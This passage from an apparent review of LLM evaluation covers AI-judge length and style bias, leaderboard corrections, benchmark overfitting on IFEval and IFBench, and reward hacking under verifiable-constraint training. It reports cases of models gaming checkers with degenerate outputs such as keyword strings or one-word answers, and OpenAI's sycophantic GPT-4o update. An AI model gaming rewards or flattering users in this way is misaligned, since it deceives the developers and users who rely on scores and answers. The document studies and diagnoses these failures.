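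MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with one follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade each of a model's 160 replies on a ten-point scale and averaged the grades. The judge sees only one model's answers at a time. Earlier tests on banned commas and lists showed that this kind of grading can miss most of what an answer leaves out.

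**Arena-Hard** uses 500 difficult prompts chosen from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) selects them by having a language model rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. The judge writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgements per model. A Bradley-Terry model converts these into a win rate, with strong losses counting more than narrow ones.

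All three procedures combine correctness, clarity, detail and instruction following into one number, and none of them uses code to check whether an answer met a constraint.

### When the judge shares the reward model's bias

In the worked example in the previous section, a bonus of 0.001 reward points per token lengthened a model's answers from 300 to 500 tokens. Suppose an AI judge has the same small preference for length, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The 200 extra tokens then add 0.2 to the log-odds of the tuned model winning, so it wins 55% of comparisons against its earlier self. If the judge's preference is twice as strong, the tuned model wins 60%. The same length bias raised both the reward and the win rate, so the higher win rate is not independent evidence that the answers improved.

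AI judges and reward models are likely to share biases. Zheng and colleagues expected GPT-4 to judge well partly because it had been tuned with RLHF, but that tuning can also pass on labellers' preference for long answers. Developers also use AI judges to label training comparisons, and Wang and colleagues warn that the judge and the policy can then develop the same blind spots. Testing the policy with the same judge won't reveal them.

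Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges prefer longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time.

GPT-4 does fairly well on that test, but the test covers only outright repetition. Dubois and colleagues instead told models to answer in as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible while still including everything necessary. GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. A strong judge can therefore spot a duplicated list and still strongly prefer detail. This preference may partly explain why the model tuned on a reward for length alone, described earlier, won nearly as many comparisons as one tuned on a learned reward.

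A judge's score can also depend much more on conversational style than on knowledge. Zheng and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B, a model without chat training, on about 3,000 good conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. With about 77 times as much conversation data, MMLU reached 47.1, but MT-Bench was almost unchanged at 6.00.

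Position bias is easier to handle than length bias. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Judging each pair in both orders cancels much of this effect, but it doesn't reduce length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also seemed to favour their own answers, although there was too little data to be sure.

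### How little disobedience costs

Most prompts in these benchmarks set no explicit constraint. MT-Bench has a few in its follow-up questions, such as a request to start every sentence with the letter A, but breaking one has little effect on the final score.

Suppose tuning makes a model's answers longer. On prompts without a constraint, its win rate against the earlier version rises from 50% to 58%. On prompts with a constraint, it falls to 30%, because the model now often breaks the constraint. If 10% of the prompts have a constraint, the overall win rate is 55.2%, which looks like clear progress. Even if the share were 26.3%, as in InstructGPT's reward-model prompts, the overall win rate would be 50.6%. It would fall below 50% only if more than 28.6% of prompts had a constraint.

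That calculation assumes the judge detects broken constraints, which is optimistic because chat models often failed to pick out the compliant answer in RewardBench 2. If the judge ignores constraints and favors longer answers, the model wins 58% of comparisons on every kind of prompt.

The damage is also hard to distinguish from noise when few prompts have constraints. If 40 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts had constraints and a model's win rate on them fell from 50% to 20%, its overall score would drop by only 1.5 points. The standard error of a win rate over 805 comparisons can be as large as 1.8 points. Reporting the win rate on constrained prompts separately would make the drop visible, though 40 prompts would give only a rough estimate.

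### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncontrolled because people showed similar preferences in the data they had analysed. The public leaderboard then gave model developers a reason to exploit the judge's preference. Dubois and colleagues responded with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice on each instruction *x*:

P(tested model preferred) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γₓ)

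- **θ** is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline.
- **Δ** is the length of the tested model's answer minus the baseline's, and **s** is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so very large differences in length add little.
- **φ** is how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this model.
- **γₓ** is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and **ψ** is how much that difficulty matters for this model.

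The team first used all the models on the leaderboard to estimate the difficulty of each instruction, then fitted θ, φ and ψ separately for each model. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

For example, suppose θ is −0.2, φ is 0.8 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the difficulty term, the log-odds are −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.41, and the model wins 60% of the time. With the length term at zero, it wins only 45% of the time.

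The correction made scores much less sensitive to instructions about length:

| Win rate, ordinary → length-controlled | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

It also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. The largest drops were among open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

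The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for this improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The original 0.94 is arguably more revealing, because even with a correlation that high, one model's score could shift by 41 points depending on how wordy it was.

#### What is still possible to game

The corrected score still varies with length. All six models that Dubois and colleagues tested scored lower when told to be concise. Some of the concise answers may have left out something useful, but Claude 2.1 still gained five points from extra detail. The regression also doesn't correct for lists or other formatting, although developers could add terms for them.

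Correcting for length also created a new weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the poor results of the shortened answers to their length and predicted that longer ones would do well. The correction therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of the length coefficient, φ, reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

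Later in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues demonstrated a more basic failure, in which giving the same answer to every prompt could achieve a high win rate.

Even without any gaming, length control doesn't measure whether a model obeys a word limit. It removes a general bonus for length but adds no penalty for writing 120 words when the user asked for fewer than 50. Estimating how two answers would compare at equal length also makes little sense when the user has specified the length.

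### Style control on human votes

Chatbot Arena's ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and fits those strengths to people's votes with a Bradley-Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · Z)

Z contains the differences between the answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the models' strengths, β, together with γ, the effect of each feature on votes. The leaderboard ranks models by β alone, which is equivalent to setting the style differences to zero. This method uses the same style coefficients for every model, whereas AlpacaEval gives each model its own length coefficient.

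The length feature is the difference in length divided by the combined length. For answers of 120 and 31 tokens, it is 89/151, or 0.59. For answers of 620 and 531 tokens, the same 89-token difference gives 0.08.

Length had the largest effect of the four features. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. The human votes evidently had some of the same biases as the AI judges.

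The method doesn't show whether people liked the length itself or the better content that came with it. For example, Li and colleagues note that explaining the reasoning behind an answer may make it both longer and better. Removing the effect of length could then unfairly penalise the model that explained its reasoning. Randomised comparisons would be a better test.

Arena-Hard can apply the same correction to its AI judge. Li and colleagues tested it by giving Llama-3.1-70B different style instructions:

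| Llama-3.1-70B's score on Arena-Hard | Ordinary | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Told to add detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Told to use markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Told not to use markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

The model's ordinary score was seven points lower when it wrote without markdown, so a developer seeking a higher rank would have had a reason to avoid plain text. Style control reduced that drop to 1.8 points and eliminated the advantage of extra detail. However, it also lowered the markdown version's score by ten points, which may be an overcorrection.

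According to the paper, changing length or markdown can't game the controlled score. But the experiment only changed the instructions given to three models, so it supports a narrower claim. Training a model directly against the controlled score would be a much harder test, because optimisation could find features the regression doesn't include.

#### The leaderboard in 2026

The company behind Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has kept adding corrections. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji counts and emotional tone after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. In August 2025, the company made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default on its Search leaderboard because style affected search votes differently. The entry for this change in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) implies that style control was already the default for ordinary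 chat. In May 2026, Arena began correcting votes from one type of battle for answer position and for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same company wrote the earlier turns.

Arena then added a factual-accuracy ranking on July 14, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). The ranking gives accuracy a default weight of 25% alongside human preference, but users have to switch it on. These additions cover some of what votes miss. A further correction for broken constraints would have to depend on the prompt, because a bulleted list that is a mistake for one user may be what another wanted.

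### Llama 4 and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with the Arena score of an experimental version, which had reached second place. The version Meta released publicly was different and later ranked 32nd. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's complaint that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and updated its policies.

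*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before the launch. Even if all 27 were equally good, the best score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high. So even with human voters, Meta could have gained both from a style they liked and from picking the best of several noisy scores, and a style correction can address only the first.

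On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It thought the new reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

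Routine offline evaluations of the update looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive. The trial relied on users' reactions, as the new reward did, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please them. A dedicated sycophancy test would have helped more than another overall preference score, and a dedicated test is also more useful for checking whether a model follows word limits.

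### The case for AI judges

The main argument for AI judges is practical. Evaluating a model costs about $20 with Arena-Hard and about $10 with AlpacaEval, whereas ranking it on Chatbot Arena takes thousands of human votes. A team can afford to test every saved version of a model with an AI judge, but few teams could collect human comparisons that often. The team can also read the judge's explanations.

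Judges also agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts, compared with 81% between two experts. These figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%, still well above the 33% expected by chance. When the experts disagreed with GPT-4, they considered its judgement reasonable 75% of the time.

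High agreement between GPT-4 and people suggests that GPT-4 can detect large differences in quality, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. If both favour longer answers, that preference will make them agree more often. Agreement also fell to about 70% when the two models being compared had similar win rates. Versions of the same model are usually that close, so a small preference for length can decide which one a developer chooses.

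Using a better judge or combining several brings the rankings closer to human ones. In the Arena-Hard experiments, the correlation with the human ranking was 70.5% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, 93.2% with GPT-4 Turbo, and 96.5% when GPT-4 Turbo was combined with Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Decentralized Arena* (2026), in which many models judge one another, reports a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements across 66 models.

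However, these figures describe rankings of whole models, where errors on individual answers can average out. LMArena, as the Arena was then called, noted that ranking models correctly and choosing the better of two answers appear to be different abilities. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. GPT-4o using Arena-Hard's prompt was right only 56.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Newer judges are much stronger, but in the IF-RewardBench test described earlier, even Gemini-3-Pro with a checklist was worse than people at ranking answers by the constraints each answer met.

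*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against relying on win rates. It found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. AI judges' rankings still correlate highly with human rankings, because those also come from preferences. A judge can therefore predict well which model people will vote for but be poor at identifying which one follows instructions.

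Arena's AutoEval, launched in July 2026, uses a reward model trained on millions of human votes to rank new models before enough people have voted on them. Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with later human results, and says the reward model predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These are strong results for predicting votes, and Arena labels the scores and updates them when human votes arrive. But if a developer trains a model on a reward learned from similar votes, AutoEval will tend to give the model high scores for the errors it learned from that reward.

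Arena's separate ranking of AI agents includes a steerability score, which is closer to a measure of instruction following. Until September 2026, the score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user's correction, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena then changed the score to cover every turn it can judge. The old version shows that even a dedicated test can reward the wrong behaviour, but Arena could see and fix this flaw because it measured steerability separately from overall preference.

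## How models overfit constraints that code can check

Checking constraints with code, such as a program that counts words, avoids AI judges' biases toward long answers and bold headings. But a benchmark scored this way covers only the kinds of constraint for which someone has written a checker, and developers can train models on those kinds until a high score is poor evidence that a model follows any others.

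### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval as a cheap, repeatable alternative to human graders and AI judges. It lists 25 types of verifiable constraint, including word and sentence counts, required and banned keywords, JSON output, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas.

To write the prompts, they attached one to three of these constraints to a simple task such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then edited every prompt by hand. The finished benchmark has 541 prompts.

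One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where, and when, and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The example answer gives the three facts in 11 words, but an answer with the wrong name would also pass the length check.

IFEval scores each answer in two ways. The strict score runs the checker on the text exactly as the model wrote it, so an answer can fail on a technicality. For example, if a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the match.

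The loose score therefore checks eight versions of the answer, the original and seven that leave out the asterisks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. The answer passes if any version does. This can cause the opposite mistake, where an answer that breaks the constraint passes. For example, a 54-word explanation of inflation that opens with the line "Sure, here is a short explanation:" breaks a 50-word limit but passes the loose check, because removing the first line leaves 48 words.

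Zhou and colleagues reported both scores for single constraints and for whole prompts, where the model has to meet every constraint:

| | Whole prompt, strict | Whole prompt, loose | Single constraint, strict | Single constraint, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

IFEval became a target because it was easy to run and most developers reported their scores on it. Many also described how they had raised those scores, usually by generating training examples with similar constraints. The report on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B mentions combining generated instructions with constraints from IFEval's own list.

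The scores soon approached the maximum. *Eureka* (2024) compared nine models and found that the stronger ones already scored close to 100% in some categories, such as answering in a given language. By mid-2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% overall.

### IFBench

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces 58 new constraints to test whether this skill carries over. Some came from people who had tried them on chat models, and the team wrote others to test basic skills such as counting and copying. A few are ordinary, such as keeping the word count between two numbers, but others are strange, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, including ten palindromes, or writing two statements for every question.

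The team attached these constraints to 300 prompts from real users that were not in any public dataset. People checked that each constraint suited its prompt and that a model could satisfy both.

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench, which tests constraints that aren't in IFEval. Leading models routinely scored 80% or more on IFEval at the time. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's small set of constraints.

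#### Scores in 2026

Frontier models now do much better. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed IFBench, published these results from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models:

| | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3–58.6% |

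These scores don't match general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's overall index but was at least 15 points behind them on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis thinks developers put more effort into coding and tool use, and instruction following rarely improves as a by-product, which could explain why a strong model scores poorly. The differences between companies probably reflect their training choices, but nobody outside those companies can tell whether the leaders trained on constraints like IFBench's.

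The May article said that IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its index "due to saturation", but promised to keep testing new models. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. All three had come out by mid-June, so the top score had hardly changed in half a year.

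According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 294 prompts five times, under loose scoring. With so few prompts, the standard error can be about two points, which is too large to rank the top three models reliably.

### Turning the checks into a reward

If a program can check a constraint, developers can also use that program to train a model. Pyatkin and colleagues call their method IF-RLVR, for instruction following through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has five steps:

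1. Take a task from the public supervised-tuning data for Tülu 3.
2. Attach one or more constraints from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a new set of 29 types for training. A list of conflicts rules out contradictory combinations.
3. Have the policy write 16 answers to the prompt.
4. Run every constraint's checker on every answer and add up the results.
5. Use GRPO to make the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

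The reward for one answer is

reward = Σ (check result × multiplier × weight)

The sum runs over the constraints in the prompt. If all the multipliers and weights are 1, the reward is the number of constraints the answer meets. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and a typical run took about a day on eight GPUs.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain inflation in under 50 words, without commas, using the word 'prices' at least twice", and the policy writes only four answers:

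| | Under 50 words | No commas | "Prices" twice | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clear 31-word explanation | Yes | No | No | 1 | −1.41 |
| A clear 120-word explanation | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| "Inflation is when things inflate" | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 0 |
| "Prices prices" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | +1.41 |

Training makes "Prices prices" more likely and makes the only answer that is both clear and short less likely. A clear answer that met all three constraints would score 3 points, the same as "Prices prices".

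### What carries over to new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data to see what helps a model follow constraints it hasn't practised.

Models did best on IFEval and IFBench after training on prompts with up to five or six constraints, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Practice at combining constraints may teach a more general skill. But a prompt with six constraints also gives up to six times as much practice as a prompt with one, so a fair comparison would hold the total number of constraints fixed.

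The team then trained models on all 29 IFTrain constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number of IFEval types. So a developer can raise a model's IFEval score by training on IFEval's constraints without much changing how well it follows unfamiliar ones.

Even within one type of constraint, performance depends on the values used in training. In one experiment, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better. The models had evidently learned something tied to particular values, so a developer who wants a model to stay within a 50-word limit should include short limits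 in training.

Leaving out whole categories of constraints gave a less clear result. IFEval scores fell most without the length or keyword constraints and hardly changed without those on capital letters or format. The starting model already met 94.2% of the format constraints, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints, so it had little left to learn about format. The small change for format is therefore weak evidence that formatting skills transfer from other practice.

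The comparison between GRPO and DPO is the best evidence in these experiments that gains on IFEval can be narrow. The team trained copies of Tülu 3 8B DPO on the same prompts, using either GRPO or a further round of DPO. Each DPO pair contained an answer that met every constraint and an answer that broke at least one.

| | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| After more DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
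| After GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO by ten points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench, a gap well within sampling error for 300 prompts. On this evidence, GRPO was much better than DPO at teaching familiar constraints but no better at teaching new ones.

Having models reason before answering may help more. Pyatkin and colleagues also applied IF-RLVR directly to base models, using a prompt format that made them reason first. The Llama 3.1 base model reached 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for the best version of Tülu 3 8B DPO, which comes from the same base model. The two runs differed in both starting model and prompt format, so the experiment doesn't show which led to the higher score.

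The timing of a constraint also seems to matter. After ordinary IF-RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on IFBench when the constraint came with the task, and 71.7 when the model first saw a finished answer and then had to rewrite it to meet the constraint. The two settings use different prompts, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But the result fits the earlier finding that Llama's and Mistral's answers kept nearly their full length when the models answered freely and applied a comma ban afterwards.

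### Overfitting or harder constraints?

A model can score low on IFBench without having overfitted to IFEval, because IFBench's constraints are harder as well as new. The team deliberately included challenging ones. Even a model not specifically trained on either constraint would fail more often at including ten palindromes than at avoiding commas.

The oldest IFEval scores help separate the two explanations. Zhou and colleagues collected GPT-4's answers in November 2023, the month they published the benchmark, so OpenAI could not have trained the model on it. GPT-4 still followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. If a large model could do that without training on IFEval, most of the gap between 80% on IFEval and less than 50% on IFBench probably reflects IFBench's harder constraints.

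Overfitting is a more convincing explanation for small models. PaLM 2 Small scored 43.1% on IFEval in 2023, and within two years models much smaller than GPT-4 were scoring over 80%. Better general training surely explains some of that improvement, but developers were also generating practice examples from IFEval's list of constraints.

A fairer test would match the difficulty of the old and new constraints, for instance by choosing ones that people find equally hard. Another would keep IFEval's constraint types and change only the wording and numbers. The experiment with sentence limits did something similar and showed a partial loss, which suggests that models learn both general skill and narrow habits.

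It is also hard to say which constraints are new. Both IFTrain and IFBench include placing a keyword at an exact position in a particular sentence, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the two sets of constraints as separate. Other constraints are closely similar. IFTrain requires one palindrome and IFBench requires ten, and both include copying a span of text, by character position in IFTrain and by word position in IFBench. These similarities probably contributed to the gains on IFBench.

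*DIAL* (2026), which trains models to follow instructions to an adjustable degree, used only 219 of the 300 IFBench prompts. It dropped prompts whose constraints duplicated or closely matched types in its training data, and prompts in which it could not locate the constraint.

High scores are now also hard to interpret. IFBench and its checkers have been public since 2025, so a model that scores 83% may have learned to follow new constraints or may have practised similar ones. A model with a high score can still do much worse in a different setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1% on IFBench but met every constraint in fewer than half of the longer conversations that Xu and colleagues built from the same collection.

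### What the training costs

The best IF-RLVR run on Tülu 3 8B DPO greatly improved constraint following and made the model a worse assistant:

| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Before | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

Preference tuning had raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 33.5, and IF-RLVR undid more than half of that gain. Knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so the loss was mostly in how the model answers. AlpacaEval's judge gives detailed answers higher scores, so if the model writes less after IF-RLVR, that would explain part of the drop.

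A second test compared the models on the IFEval and IFBench prompts themselves. GPT-4.1 rated how well each answer did the task, using a version of the prompt without the constraint, and gave higher ratings to the model from before IF-RLVR. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model, because following a constraint missing from the judge's prompt, such as using no word twice in a tiramisu recipe, can lower an answer's rating. Comparing only answers that met the constraint would show how much of the drop in ratings was avoidable.

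The worst outputs are recognizable without a judge. One training-style prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more for every one-yuan price cut. The user asks which price cut maximizes daily profit and adds four constraints: use "interview" at least five times, write at least 972 words, highlight at least six sections, and include the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder".

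The profit after a cut of *x* yuan is (40 − x)(20 + 25x), which peaks at 10,404 yuan when x = 19.6. The model wrote "call implement physical shoulder interview interview" in bold, over and over, and did not attempt the calculation. This string meets all four constraints once it passes 972 words.

The prompt is partly to blame, since solving this problem requires neither 972 words nor the word "shoulder". But the reward also favors strings of keywords, even when a proper answer could pass. Suppose a proper answer passes every check 70% of the time, because it sometimes misses a keyword or runs short, and a string of keywords passes 99% of the time. If the policy writes both equally often and earns 1 point for passing every check and 0 otherwise, GRPO gives the string an average advantage of +0.40 and the proper answer −0.40, so the policy will drift towards the string.

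In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain with a reward that was high only if an answer met every constraint. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of the answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the full reward.

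That result supports the explanation that models learn to write less to avoid breaking constraints, which the comma-ban experiments left open. It doesn't show that the developers of those models used such a reward. Pyatkin and colleagues also saw the problem and tried adding a reward model's score to the checks, which the next section examines.

### Constraints on one part of a document

People often want a constraint to apply to only part of an answer, such as when they ask for an English report with a French summary. IFEval and IFBench run their checkers on the whole answer, so they can't test whether a model put the French in the right place.

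Goldstein and colleagues, mostly at AI21 Labs, built LIFT-Bench to test this. In each of its main tasks, a model has to write a document that follows a given outline and meets the constraints listed under each heading. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, one section has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and describe the event's origins. Code checks the language and counts the uses of "tournament" in that section alone, while an AI judge checks the content. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and the other constraints for 90%.

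For comparison, a set of "flat" tasks has no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole document. The team tested 17 models on 784 tasks in total:

| Average score | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
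| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models did much better with constraints on sections, even though the tasks containing them had far more constraints in total. The gap remained for all but one model among tasks with ten constraints or fewer.

The low scores on flat tasks probably come from the layout of the prompts rather than from contradictory constraints. The section tasks list their constraints as bullet points under each heading, while the flat tasks run them together in ordinary prose. LIFT's generator doesn't check a task's constraints against one another, so some may conflict, but GPT-5.5 still scored above 0.9 on the tasks with the busiest sections, which had up to eight constraints each. Giving models the flat constraints as a list would test whether layout is the cause.

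Smaller models were also more affected by constraints elsewhere in the document. When the team kept the number of constraints on a section fixed and added more to the other sections, GPT-5 nano's score on the unchanged section fell by about 5.5% with each increase, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3.

#### Training on sections

The team also released training tasks of the same kind, LIFT-Train. Most of the reward depends on constraints, including what each section has to cover, so a bare list of keywords earns very little. Answers stayed long throughout training, with a median between 389 and 533.5 words, and none of the high-scoring ones had fewer than 30 words. The effect on benchmark scores was narrower:

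| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

AdvancedIF and ComplexBench use instructions written by people and resemble neither training set. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that LIFT-Train raised both scores while IFTrain lowered them, but no change was larger than two points. Each training set greatly improved scores on the benchmark it was built for and had little effect on the other set's benchmark. Rewarding content kept the answers from collapsing, but the model still specialised in one collection of constraints.

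Even the 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench may overstate the improvement, because the same AI judge supplied part of the reward and part of the final score. When the team compared this judge with people on 305 constraints, it accepted 45 of the 78 answers that people had rejected. It accepted 68 of them when it was shown the whole document instead of the relevant section.

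## Rewarding the constraint and the answer together

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that do well on IFBench also do what the user asked. IFBench's checkers measured constraint satisfaction, and three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated response quality from 1 to 10. Frontier models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower quality ratings.

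To test whether the high scorers were simply worse at the tasks, the team also gave the models the same requests without the constraints. Every model then received high ratings. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an extreme example. Its explanation in reply to a plain request scored 9.33 on average. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which averaged 2.00. That answer passed the check, so a leaderboard based on IFBench's pass rate counts it as a complete success. The constraint didn't force the model to omit the explanation, since a full explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers.

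### The Olmo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning

Differences between companies' models can have many causes. Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison because Ai2 published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers.

Ai2's own results show a similar trade-off. Ai2's *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* page lists these scores for the last two stages of training:

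| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| IFEval | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 57.9 |

The AlpacaEval score already corrects for length, so shorter answers are unlikely to explain the whole ten-point drop. The constraint checks may not have caused it either, because only 38,000 of the roughly 172,000 prompts for this kind of model tested constraints. The rest covered mathematics, code and general chat.

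The reward doesn't measure the quality of answers to constraint prompts. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), such an answer earned 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. An AI judge rewarded quality only on the separate chat prompts. A model trained this way can learn to write well only when a prompt has no constraints, and otherwise just to pass the check.

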